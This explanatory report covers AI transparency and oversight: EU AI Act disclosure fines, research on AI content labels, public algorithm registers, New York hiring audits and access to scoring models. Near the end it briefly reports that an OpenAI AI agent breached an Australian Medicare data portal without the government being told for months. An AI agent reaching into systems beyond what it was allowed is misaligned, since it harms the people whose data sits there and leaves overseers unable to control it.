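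Whether a tenant-screening score is high-risk under the AI Act depends on what it predicts. The Act lists assessing creditworthiness as a high-risk use, but not renting a private home. A score based on unpaid debts probably qualifies, while one that predicts whether a tenant will be noisy may not. A landlord can't easily tell which kind he has bought, and an applicant is even less likely to know.

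The EU's rules do not cover, or barely cover, route planners, search tools that only retrieve information, systems that support decisions not on the high-risk list, and fakes made by private individuals. Several of these exemptions are sensible. A notice on every spam filter would teach people to ignore notices, a problem the Commission acknowledges. But legislators have mostly asked whether AI might deceive someone, and a ranking or score can greatly affect people without deceiving them.

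### Who enforces the duty to tell

A company that breaks Article 50 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 3% figure is higher once turnover passes €500 million. For small and medium-sized firms, the limit is the lower of the two amounts, so a firm with a turnover of €10 million can be fined at most €300,000. EU institutions can be fined up to €750,000.

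National regulators enforce most of the rules. The EU's AI Office handles systems whose provider also built the underlying model, and those inside very large platforms and search engines. No fine under Article 50 seems to have become public in its first four months. It is too early to conclude much from this, since investigations take time and some countries were late in setting up the authorities that carry them out.

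California's bot law has been in force since 2019 but doesn't seem to have produced a well-known penalty. The need to prove intent to deceive is a more likely explanation than widespread compliance. The state's companion-chatbot law lets people harmed by a violation sue for at least $1,000 per violation, so its enforcement depends less on prosecutors' priorities. South Korea has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year of its law, and the maximum fine of 30 million won (roughly $20,000) is negligible for a large company.

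Anyone in the EU can complain to a regulator about a suspected breach, but a person fooled by an undisclosed chatbot doesn't know there is a reason to complain. Regulators can also investigate on their own initiative. They can test a public chatbot in a few minutes, but they need access to a bank's records to find out whether it used a model on a loan application.

American state laws also face federal pressure. Trump's December 2025 order asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules. The order can't overturn a state law by itself, which would take an act of Congress or a court ruling. Notices about AI in hiring and lending are probably the most exposed, since the order proposed no exemption for them.

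## What AI labels do to the people who see them

A legal duty to label AI content helps the public only if someone applies the label, it survives copying and reposting, and people notice it, believe it and judge the content differently because of it. Researchers have studied each step, and some labels are lost or lose some of their effect at every one.

### How often platforms apply labels

In September 2026, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues used ten popular AI tools to make realistic images and videos of a person walking down a street (*Drowning in AI Slop*, 2026). They posted all 17 files on Instagram, TikTok and X, and also posted the eight videos on YouTube. A day later, the platforms had labelled 36 of the 59 posts (61%). Free tools could detect a machine-readable AI signal in 15 of the 17 files, so missing signals explain few of the unlabelled posts.

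Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reports a similar test from March 2026, in which a journalist posted more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools.

| Platform | AI posts labelled, March 2026 (Indicator) | AI posts labelled, September 2026 (Rijsbosch and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% | 82% |
| TikTok | About a third | 59% |
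| YouTube | About half | 63% |
| X | Not tested | 41% |
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |

In an earlier audit in October 2025, Indicator found labels on 169 of 516 posts, so platforms seem to be improving. But the tests used different AI tools, and results vary a lot by tool. According to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media*, YouTube labelled every OpenAI file in March but missed the one OpenAI video in the September test.

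These were also easy cases, since the files came straight from the tools and nobody had tried to hide their origin. Rijsbosch and colleagues therefore collected 10,722 posts by other people, using search words such as "war", "flood" and "trump" along with a few AI terms, and examined a random 500 by hand. Among the posts from the searches on sensitive topics, they found 43 deepfakes, of which only 14 carried a platform's AI label. With so few cases, the true share of such deepfakes that are labelled could be between about 20% and 47%. The deepfakes in the sample with public view counts had a median of 160,000 views.

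The researchers counted a post as AI-made only if they saw clear signs of it, so they probably missed the most convincing fakes. The audit was also done before 2 December 2026, when the EU's marking duty began to cover older AI systems, so it can't show the effect of that change.

### Marks that copying removes

Platforms rely heavily on metadata to detect AI content, but a screenshot is enough to remove that metadata. When Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their own posts, they found that the platforms had stripped out most of the original signals, except those that Google's and OpenAI's own verification tools can read. Only TikTok consistently added a signal of its own to the files it had labelled.

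If someone saves a labelled clip from Instagram and posts it on TikTok, the Instagram label is lost, and the metadata that prompted it is probably lost too. An invisible watermark may remain in the clip, but it helps viewers only if TikTok checks for it, and the detection methods TikTok publicly names are metadata and the use of its own AI effects. TikTok viewers may see no notice, even though the AI company and Instagram both followed the rules.

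The Washington Post found much the same in an earlier test with an AI-made video. According to the AI Incident Database, none of the platforms the Post tried kept the video's Content Credentials, a signed record of where a file came from. Only YouTube gave viewers any notice, in a description they had to click to open.

### Noticing a label and believing it

Some labels are still out of sight. In the 2026 audit, every label on TikTok and X was visible on the post itself, compared with 82% on YouTube and 60% on Instagram. *Signals of Provenance* (2025), a study of sighted and blind users, found that both groups had trouble finding notices in descriptions and menus. Blind users often missed even a one-line label on the post.

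People can miss or skip even a prominent AI notice. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) had 40 people read news articles in a laboratory. They put the notice at the top of the page and told participants to read it first. Six people still missed or skipped it in at least one session, and people scrolling on their phones will presumably miss more.

People who do read a label generally believe it. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed Americans a short political message that AI had written. Among participants told that an AI model wrote it, 94.6% believed this. Without a label, 31% thought AI had written it, 39% thought a person had, and the rest were unsure. The argument about invisible AI starts from people's failure to recognise it, and a label can almost eliminate that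 failure among those who read it.

People may read too much into an AI label. Prajod and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people distrusted headlines labelled as AI-generated, even true ones, because they assumed AI had written the whole article without human supervision.

### An article about basic income

The best evidence on how labels affect readers' judgement comes from Britain. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) reports a mid-2024 experiment with 3,861 adults from a panel that recruits people at randomly chosen addresses. Its results are therefore more representative than those of most label studies, which use volunteers from online work sites.

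Everyone read an article about universal basic income, a regular payment to people whether or not they work, on a page designed to look like BBC News. Wang and colleagues varied three things at random, which produced eight groups (2 × 2 × 2):

- **The label.** Half the participants saw a circular "AI" icon at the end of the article and the sentence "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence". The others saw no label.
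- **A reminder about AI.** Before the article, half read a short explanation of generative AI and its growing use in news, and answered a question about how much they had heard of it.
- **The slant.** Half read an article that gave only the benefits of basic income, and half read one that also covered the costs.

They then answered four questions. The table shows how the label changed the average answer.

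| Question | Scale | Effect of the label |
|---|---|---|
| How accurate is the information? | 5 points | −0.163 |
| How interested are you in learning more about the policy? | 4 points | −0.096 |
| How likely are you to support the policy? | 5 points | −0.022 (not significant) |
| How concerned are you about misinformation in online news? | 5 points | −0.014 (not significant) |

The fall in perceived accuracy is real but small, equivalent to about one reader in six giving a score one point lower and everyone else answering as before. The label had no detectable effect on support for the policy, and the sample was large enough to make a big drop unlikely. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published figures, runs from about −0.11 to 0.06. Similarly, the workers in Margalit and Raviv's experiment disliked their algorithmic boss but didn't change their minds about algorithms in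 government.

The reminder about AI made the label less damaging, though Wang and colleagues had expected the opposite. The label reduced perceived accuracy by roughly 0.24 points among people who had read no reminder and by only about 0.08 among those who had. The researchers suggest that the reminder made AI-written news seem more normal. If so, the penalty may be smaller now than in 2024, when 53% of those asked had heard little or nothing about generative AI. The article's slant did not significantly change the label's effect on perceived accuracy.

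The experiment tested one article on one policy, and people saw the label once. It also named ChatGPT, so people's opinions of that particular product may have affected their responses.

### Persuasion and unlabelled posts

Gallegos and colleagues tested persuasion more directly. In July 2024 they asked 1,601 Americans for their views on one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Participants then read a message in favour of the policy and gave their views again. GPT-4o had written all the messages, but the researchers told some participants that the message came from an "expert AI model", told others that it came from a human policy expert, and told the rest nothing about the author.

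The messages raised support by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. People who saw the AI label moved 1.04 points less than those who saw the human label, and 0.11 points more than those who saw no label. Neither difference was significant, and the label had no significant effect on how accurate people thought the message was. Wang and colleagues did find an effect on perceived accuracy, possibly because "expert AI model" sounds more reassuring than "ChatGPT". In both experiments, labels made little or no difference to political opinion.

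This helps a ministry that wants to use AI in its leaflets, and it suggests that labels may not protect voters from AI propaganda. But Gallegos and colleagues deliberately chose messages that relied on evidence, about policies on which few people had firm views. A label might matter more on an invented personal story.

Labels also affect how people see content that doesn't have them. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) asked 1,354 people in the EU and the US whether the claims in 24 news posts with pictures were true. Half the claims were false and half the pictures were AI-made, in every combination. One group saw no labels, one saw correct labels on all the AI pictures, and one saw some misplaced labels.

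People rejected false claims with AI pictures slightly more often with a label (84.9%) than without one (82.1%). But labels made people less willing to believe true claims with AI pictures, and more willing to believe false claims with real photographs. Participants seem to have treated the label as a sign that the claim was false, and its absence as a sign that the claim was true. Overall, people who saw labels were very slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones.

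Höltervennhoff and colleagues suggest that people may assume the platform has checked whatever it leaves unlabelled. This could mislead them about real photographs with false captions, which are an old and common form of misinformation. According to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), earlier studies of fact-checking warnings found the same effect, and it persisted even when researchers explained how the warnings worked.

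The effect of labels on false posts looks even smaller after accounting for how many posts get a visible label. Suppose 1,000 people each see a different deepfake on a sensitive topic. At the audited rate, about 330 of the deepfakes have a label, and about 280 have one that is visible without a click. If a visible label raises the rejection rate by 2.8 points, as in the experiment, labels lead about eight more people to reject the false claim. The estimate is rough because it combines studies that measured different things. It may also be too low, since most participants rejected the false claims even without a label, and people may be less suspicious when they aren't taking a test.

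AI labels don't always make people believe a post less. The Debrief reports on a Chinese experiment with short science posts, some accurate and some imitating online rumours, in which an AI label made the misinformation seem more credible. This may be because people who think of AI as an expert treat the label as a recommendation.

### How much to tell readers

A longer notice can describe what a person did and what AI did, which should correct the assumption that AI did everything. Prajod and colleagues tested this with articles that had no notice, a one-line notice or a paragraph-long notice. The paragraph described the steps AI had helped with, stated that a journalist had reviewed the article and gave an address for reporting errors. Their results cover the 34 people who had spotted the notices.

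About half said they would subscribe to the outlet when there was no notice, compared with 44% after the one-line notices and 28% after the detailed ones. Detailed notices also lowered trust in lifestyle articles, though not in political ones. Yet 22 of the 34 preferred the detailed version when they saw both, and 17 said they thought well of outlets that disclose their use of AI. People apparently value this openness even though the details can make them less willing to subscribe.

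Readers also looked up an article's source more often when there was a notice. Each look-up used one token, and participants believed that tokens were limited. They used 0.31 tokens per article without a notice, 0.42 with a one-line notice and 0.46 with a paragraph-long one. Looking up sources is the closest behaviour to scrutiny in these experiments, and the increase could mean that labels make people check more carefully. However, everyone read the articles without notices first, so they may just have become more used to the token system. In interviews, more people gave interest in the topic than trust as a reason for checking.

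Only 16 people saw the one-line notices and 18 saw the detailed ones, and the drop in subscriptions for detailed notices as a whole fell just short of statistical significance. The study is better evidence of what readers want from a notice than of how much a notice reduces a newspaper's subscriptions.

### What honesty costs

People may trust someone less for admitting to using AI, whatever they think of the work. *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments on AI disclosure by professors, job applicants, designers, managers and investment funds. In every one, participants trusted those who disclosed their use of AI less than those who did not.

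*Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports some of the figures from the experiments, which had more than 5,000 participants. Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted a graphic designer 20% less. Saying that AI had only proofread the work, or that a person had checked it, did not remove this loss of trust. It was smaller but still present among people who liked technology and thought AI was accurate.

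In a 2026 follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, Schilke and Reimann looked for the reason. They asked 94 people to imagine working in a warehouse and showed them a letter in which the managing director dismissed a colleague. Some also saw that he had drafted it with ChatGPT. Their average trust in him was 2.38, about 15% lower than the 2.81 among those who saw no mention of AI. They also found his way of working less typical and considered him less committed to his job and less authentic.

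Schilke and Reimann argue that people first notice that using AI is unusual, which then makes them wonder whether the director cares about his work and means what he writes. The experiment shows that disclosure lowered all the ratings but, as they acknowledge, not that a fall in one caused a fall in another. People would also particularly expect a human touch in a dismissal letter. If Schilke and Reimann are right, the penalty should shrink as AI becomes ordinary, which fits the effect of the reminder in the British experiment.

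### When it pays to keep quiet

If disclosing AI use reduces trust, companies and officials have a reason not to disclose it. Voluntary disclosure should then be rare, and the available figures fit this. Hardly any of the AI-flagged newspaper articles that Russell and colleagues checked disclosed the use of AI. On social media, Rijsbosch and colleagues found an AI keyword in the caption of only one of the 43 deepfakes on sensitive topics. They also cite studies in which labelled posts got less engagement, which gives creators another reason not to disclose. These findings don't prove that people stayed silent to protect their reputation, since some will not have thought about disclosure.

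People who expect to be found out have less incentive to hide their use of AI. Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell further when a third party exposed someone's use of AI than when the person admitted it. In an article for the University of Arizona, they conclude that openness may be the better policy.

Whether hiding AI use preserves more trust than disclosing it depends on the chance of exposure. Let *d* be the trust someone loses by disclosing, *e* the trust they lose if exposed, and *p* the chance of exposure. Someone who stays silent loses *p* × *e* on average, which is less than they would lose by disclosing whenever *p* is below *d* ÷ *e*. Suppose disclosure reduces trust by 16% and exposure reduces it by twice as much, a figure invented for illustration. Silence then preserves more trust if the chance of exposure is below one in two. Even if exposure reduced trust by five times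 as much, silence would preserve more trust at any chance below one in five.

For a single email or essay, the chance of exposure is probably much lower than that, because most people can't reliably recognise AI-written text. The chance grows with repeated use. If each undisclosed article has a 1% chance of exposure, a newspaper that publishes 100 of them has a 63% chance of at least one being exposed (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). A large newspaper therefore has more reason to be open than a freelancer does. A bank that uses AI to score loan applicants has very little reason to be open, because the incentive to stay quiet is strongest where AI is hardest to detect from outside.

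Schilke and Reimann found that disclosing AI use reduced trust whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory. If regulators rarely check, companies that obey a disclosure law lose trust while those that ignore it do not. They therefore recommend pairing any legal duty to disclose with strong enforcement, which makes getting caught more likely and more expensive.

### Readers, customers and citizens

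Nearly all of these experiments measure what readers or customers think, such as whether an article is accurate, a message is convincing or a designer deserves trust. If a reader marks an article down for using AI, that doesn't show that she would ask the publisher for an explanation, complain to a regulator or change her mind about how the law should treat AI.

Some of the studies come close to these questions without answering them. Wang and colleagues asked about support for basic income, not for any rule about AI. Of the 34 people Prajod and colleagues interviewed, 24 wanted government rules on disclosing AI in news, but all 34 had seen notices by then, so there was no comparison group. In Höltervennhoff and colleagues' survey, 75.7% of those who had seen labels wanted them on real platforms, but the researchers did not ask the group that had seen none.

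None of the experiments counted complaints or tested whether people knew who was responsible for the AI. Prajod and colleagues' participants saw the address for reporting errors as a step towards accountability, but the study didn't test whether anyone would write to it. Researchers could easily test this by putting an error in the article and counting the messages. They could also ask readers afterwards who had decided to use AI. An "AI-generated" label doesn't include that information, so it does little for traceability.

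The experiments also provide little evidence about how people respond after seeing many labels. Most showed people a few notices in one sitting, while someone on social media may soon see dozens a day, mostly on harmless pictures. People tend to stop noticing signals they rarely need to act on. Several participants in Prajod and colleagues' study compared long AI notices to cookie banners, which people accept without reading. Tech Policy Press' *AI disclosure labels risk becoming digital background noise* blames companies for treating labels as a legal formality that is met as long as a notice exists somewhere.

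There is little direct evidence of label fatigue. *A label does not change behavior* mentions a 2026 study that followed people over time and found that the effect of AI labels on what they shared had fallen significantly after 18 days. Labels may also lose their meaning as AI content becomes the norm, because a label on nearly every post would no longer distinguish one post from another. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* describes an earlier experiment in which people distrusted Airbnb profiles they thought AI had written, but only when they believed that humans had written others in the set.

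If people stopped reacting to AI labels, honest companies would lose less trust by disclosing their use of AI. Fatigue also counts against labelling every AI picture, which most participants in Höltervennhoff and colleagues' focus groups wanted. People should be less likely to tire of notices in letters refusing loans, because they get few such letters and have a reason to read them closely. However, the experiments described here tested articles, posts, pictures and messages from colleagues, not notices in such letters.

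## Registers, audits and other oversight that does not depend on users noticing

Labels and notices assume that people must know about AI before anyone can hold those who use it to account. The best reason to doubt this is that people safely rely on many things they can't judge for themselves. Diners can't see salmonella in their chicken and passengers know nothing about how their aircraft is maintained, but inspectors check restaurants and aircraft for them. If inspectors could also check credit-scoring models, it would matter much less that a borrower had never heard of the one used to score her.

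The woman with the bank letter may already have some protection of this kind. In 2011 US bank regulators issued guidance telling banks to keep an inventory of their models and have them tested by people who did not build them. These checks do not depend on borrowers knowing that a model exists.

But some failures in food and flying are obvious. Food poisoning shows up within days and a plane crash is on the news within minutes, so inspectors soon learn when they have overlooked something. They get no such warning when a lending model wrongly refuses one good borrower in fifty.

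### Inspections and complaints

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) describes two ways the US Congress can supervise government agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress examines a sample of agencies' activities to find and discourage violations. In "fire alarm" oversight, it sets up procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine decisions, accuse agencies of breaking the rules and seek a remedy. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026) gives annual budget hearings as an example of a patrol and the 2014 investigation of veterans' hospitals as an example of a fire alarm. That investigation followed reports by CNN and the Department of Veterans Affairs' inspector general about long waits and deaths on waiting lists.

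McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators have good reasons to prefer fire alarms. Legislators on patrol spend much of their time on decisions that turn out to be fine or that no voter minds, whereas a complaint comes from somebody who will be grateful for help. With fire alarms, citizens and interest groups also do much of the work of looking for problems.

Invisible AI mainly disables "fire alarm" oversight, which relies on complaints, because people can't complain about a model they don't know about. An inspector with the power to open an agency's files can test the model on past claims whether or not anyone has complained. Journalists, unions and campaigners can still raise some alarms on other people's behalf, as ProPublica did with COMPAS.

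Inspectors still have to know where to look. They can find a restaurant by its sign, but nothing on the outside of an office building shows that a scoring model is in use there. Algorithm registers can help inspectors find these systems, even if hardly any member of the public ever reads one.

### Four public lists

Britain, the Netherlands and the United States publish lists of the algorithms that government bodies use. EU law requires a database that will also include systems sold by private companies.

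| | What an entry should describe | Entries in 2026 | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK transparency records | How and why a body uses the tool, its data, technology and risks | 125 | Councils and police forces need not take part |
| Dutch algorithm register | What the algorithm does, its status and any impact assessment | 1,450 in June | Many municipalities; some criminal investigation tools |
| US federal inventories | Purpose, outputs, supplier and data, plus safeguards for high-impact uses | 3,611 in April | Defence, intelligence, national security systems and most research |
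| EU high-risk database | Provider, purpose and, for most systems, basic logic | None | The database doesn't exist yet; the public won't see police and border entries |

The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard dates from 2021. Each record has a plain summary for the public and a more detailed part for experts. The government announced in 2024 that the standard would become compulsory, and that November the *Guardian* reported that no Whitehall department had registered a tool since. *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI site, reports that the rule took effect for central government in 2025 and that by the end of that year departments had published records for all the tools they had identified. The promise to publish these records did not cover the departments' associated public bodies, which deliver many services. The press has embarrassed ministers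 by reporting how few records the list held, but no well-known scandal seems to have begun with a record on it.

The Dutch register is larger and broader. It had 109 entries when it opened in December 2022, according to Gemeente.nu's *Meerderheid gemeenten publiceert geen risico algoritmes* (2024). The Dutch Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026) shows 513 participating organisations, with 69 entries from Amsterdam alone, but dozens of municipalities had not joined and dozens more had joined but published nothing. The register also includes simple rules, such as a decision tree that helps the health inspectorate decide which new care providers to look at first, so it could cover a calculation like Robodebt's averaging.

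Parliament has applied much of the pressure to fill the Dutch register. Its motions pushed ministries to promise dates for publishing their riskier algorithms, according to a 2025 letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house. The tax authority had 84 algorithms to register and had published 35 entries, according to another letter to the house that year. The agency that now pays childcare benefit, the benefit at the centre of the Dutch scandal, planned to register its algorithms only in 2026. One ministry told the house that registration takes scarce staff and expertise. In October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit counted 433 AI systems in central government and found only 5% of them in the register.

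In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) sets out how agencies must report their uses of AI. They report common office uses, such as summarising documents, once for the whole agency, and other uses individually. They can withhold information that the law protects from disclosure, but not to hide mistakes or avoid embarrassment. A use is "high-impact" if it is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Once a high-impact use is fully deployed, agencies must also report on testing, monitoring and appeals.

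Even the number of AI uses in the US federal government is uncertain. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reports 56 agencies and 105% growth in a year, while Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports 41 agencies and 69% growth. Most of the difference in growth comes from the 2024 total, which was 1,757 in the first count and about 2,130 in the second, judging by its percentages. Only about half of the 3,611 reported uses were in operation or on trial, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026).

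The list is weakest on the uses that matter most. Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some required information about safeguards. The inventories also left out AI used by the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team. And 32 uses that agencies had flagged as affecting rights or safety in 2024 were no longer classed as high-impact in 2025, including nine in law enforcement at the Justice Department. In more than half of these cases, agencies said the AI was not "the principal basis" for a decision, a loophole similar to the one in Article 22 of the GDPR.

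The EU database is the only one of the four that will cover private products, but it is not open yet. Henning (2026), in *EU's high-risk AI database pushed back to mid-to-late 2027*, explains that the 2026 amendments postponed most rules for high-risk systems but not the separate article on registration. Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including business registration requirement for Annex III high-risk AI systems* treats that article as having applied since 2 August 2026. Companies may therefore already have to register in a database that the Commission will open a year late.

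Even when it opens, the database will leave out much of what affected people would want to know. Under the European Commission's *Article 49*, police, migration and border systems go into a section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can see. Public authorities must register the high-risk systems they use, but private companies that use them don't have to. A borrower could therefore learn that a scoring product exists, but not that her bank has bought it and uses it.

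Published information can also be hard to find. Australia has required its agencies to publish statements about their AI since February 2025. A year later, ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) reported that many were hard to find or gave readers little information.

### What outsiders did with the American lists

The US inventories have been most useful to people who already had a lead. 404 Media had already revealed that immigration agents were using Mobile Fortify, a phone app that identifies people by their faces, when the Department of Homeland Security published its inventory in January 2026. The entry for the app named its supplier, the Japanese company NEC. Biometric Update's *ICE facial recognition app Mobile Fortify powered by NEC* describes this as settling a long-standing question. Days later, Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls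 From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) used federal records to show the scale of the databases behind the app. Democratic members of Congress also pressed the department about it.

Homeland Security revised its AI inventory in July, three months after the deadline for putting safeguards in place. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) compared the two versions. The border agency had lowered the status of an identity tool for travellers and deleted its description of the tool's safeguards, without explaining why. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had moved a licence-plate reader from operational back to pilot, a category with looser rules, and had also removed its safeguard entries. A translation tool for immigration interviews had been in use for a year before the public inventory listed it as deployed.

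ICE also retired "Hurricane Score", which since 2019 had rated people with immigration cases from one to five on how likely they were to abscond. Experts could only guess why, so outsiders cannot tell whether criticism had any effect, though the comparison did show which questions to ask. Agencies have to list a retired system for only one more year, so following its history requires keeping old copies of the list.

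### New York's hiring audits

New York City went further than a register by requiring outside audits. Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, applies to employers that use automated tools to screen applicants or choose whom to promote. They may use one only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year and they have published a summary of the results. They must also give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice. Fines start at $500 and can reach $1,500 for each later violation.

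The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. Suppose it selects 40% of male applicants and 25% of female ones. The women's "impact ratio" is their rate divided by the highest rate, or 0.625 (25 ÷ 40). The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish that figure and keep using the tool. But American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, so an employer with a poor result has a good reason to publish nothing.

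Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The researchers couldn't tell how many employers were breaking the law, because it covers only tools that largely replace human judgement and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An employer with no audit on its website might be breaking the law, using a tool the law doesn't cover, or using no tool at all.

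The compliance rate depends on how many of the 391 employers used a tool that the law covers, which is unknown. If 10% did, about 39 should have published an audit, and nearly half of them complied. If 50% did, about 196 should have published one, and fewer than one in ten complied.

Later evidence suggests widespread non-compliance. New York's state comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported on the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible department had received two complaints about hiring tools in two years. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, but the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. Three quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline went to the wrong place.

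The audit covered only 32 companies, and its findings were not proven violations. Even so, the case is the clearest test of McCubbins and Schwartz's two models on invisible AI. Applicants rarely know that software has rejected them, so relying on complaints uncovered almost nothing in a city of more than eight million people, whereas a modest inspection by competent auditors found possible violations at once.

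A missing entry is easier to interpret when organisations must also report that they use no AI or consider themselves exempt. Under the Office of Management and Budget rules, a US agency that uses no AI must say so publicly, and a missing statement is itself a violation. In the EU, a company that decides its system falls outside the high-risk rules, even though it belongs to a listed category, must still register it. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* notes that the 2026 amendments simplified this duty but kept it. Inspectors could therefore start with the companies that have exempted themselves. New York could require large employers to state each year whether they use a hiring tool, which would take very little work for those that don't.

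### What journalists, auditors and courts can reach

Freedom-of-information laws let outsiders see records that officials have not published. In 2024 the Public Law Project, a British legal charity, used these laws to obtain a government analysis of a model that picks benefit claims for fraud checks. The analysis found disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. Officials blacked out which groups fared worse, arguing that fraudsters could exploit the details.

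Rotterdam used a model to score welfare recipients and choose which ones to investigate, but stopped in 2021 after the city's own audit office criticised it. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative journalism group, and the magazine *WIRED* then obtained the model and ran invented people through it. In 2023 they reported that being a mother or speaking poor Dutch could raise a person's score. The auditors had criticised the model without this evidence, but the reporters could show readers how it treated people like them.

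Companies often refuse to reveal how their software works, saying that it is a trade secret. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence of Eric Loomis, whose judge had seen his COMPAS score, although neither Loomis nor the judge could find out how the software had weighed his answers. The court required only that future reports include warnings about the tool's limits. Houston's school district rated teachers with a private company's secret formula, and in 2017 a federal judge allowed the teachers' lawsuit to proceed because they had no way to check their scores. The district settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers on the basis of scores they couldn't verify.

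ProPublica was able to investigate COMPAS without its formula because a public records request to a Florida sheriff's office gave it the scores of thousands of people. This method works when a public body holds both the scores and the outcomes. A bank has no duty to answer such requests, and nobody outside it knows which of the applicants it refused would have repaid a loan.

In its 2025 ruling on the Austrian phone contract, the EU's Court of Justice held that a company can't refuse an explanation simply by claiming a trade secret. It must show the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer should see. This compromise lets an independent institution examine the information even if the customer learns little.

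The Regulatory Review's *The Hidden Governance in AI* argues that many agencies buy AI through a process that limits their access to the information they need to assess it, and gives the public no say in design choices that amount to policy. Santoro thinks audits come too late because designers settle the important trade-offs long before residents see the results. He wants governments to set limits on a system's objectives and make suppliers prove that their systems meet those limits before winning a contract.

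He is right that an audit for errors won't find a bad objective. But software is easier to change than a finished bridge, and an audit that measures who gains and who loses can show officials a trade-off they did not know they had made. Someone also has to check later that the conditions in a contract are being met, so his proposal adds to audits more than it replaces them.

### Overseers who did not know

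Institutions can make up for users' lack of awareness only if they are told about incidents. In June 2026 an AI agent belonging to OpenAI breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the government was not told until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". For about three months, neither patients nor ministers could ask questions about the breach, and greater public awareness of AI would not have helped.

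Aviation deals with this problem by making failure to report an offence. American airlines must notify accident investigators immediately after a crash or certain serious incidents, so investigators don't have to discover them. A similar duty for AI companies would have to cover what their agents do to other people's systems as well as to their customers.

In the second case, the government itself withheld the information. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to the most advanced AI models up to 30 days before their release. As of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, as The Information (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a published list of dangerous capabilities might help criminals.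 But in Bovens's terms, the testers have become an actor who also owes an explanation, and Congress and the public can't tell whether the inspections are strict or token without knowing what officials test for or what happens when a model does badly.

### Who pays for the inspectors

Inspection needs a budget and a legal mandate, which politicians usually provide when the public is paying attention. The United States passed its meat inspection law in 1906, months after Upton Sinclair's *The Jungle* disgusted readers with its account of Chicago's slaughterhouses. Congress created a single aviation agency in 1958, two years after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing 128 people. The Dutch algorithm register followed the childcare benefits scandal. Diners and passengers can ignore inspectors today partly because earlier generations were alarmed enough to demand inspection.

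Without that demand, governments have been slow to set up AI oversight. The European Commission (2025) cited delays in appointing national authorities among its reasons for postponing AI Act rules that those authorities were supposed to enforce, and few voters noticed. In early 2026, Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance* (2026) reported that several member states still had no enforcement body. Existing regulators can also lose the means to do their work. In April 2025 the Trump administration tried to dismiss roughly 1,500 of the 1,700 staff of the CFPB, the regulator that had counted the banks' chatbots, and a long court battle followed.

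The reply has limits, because specialist bodies that already have powers can use them quietly, as the US bank regulators and California's Civil Rights Council did. They seem to need public support only occasionally, when a legislature creates them or someone tries to cut their budget, and this doesn't require every borrower to recognise the model that scored her.

That support is harder to win when the harm is scattered, but inspectors can partly make up for this by publishing what they find. Rotterdam's auditors and New York's comptroller both published findings about problems that almost nobody had complained about, and identified the body responsible. But New York's comptroller could do this only because the office already had the staff and the legal right to investigate.
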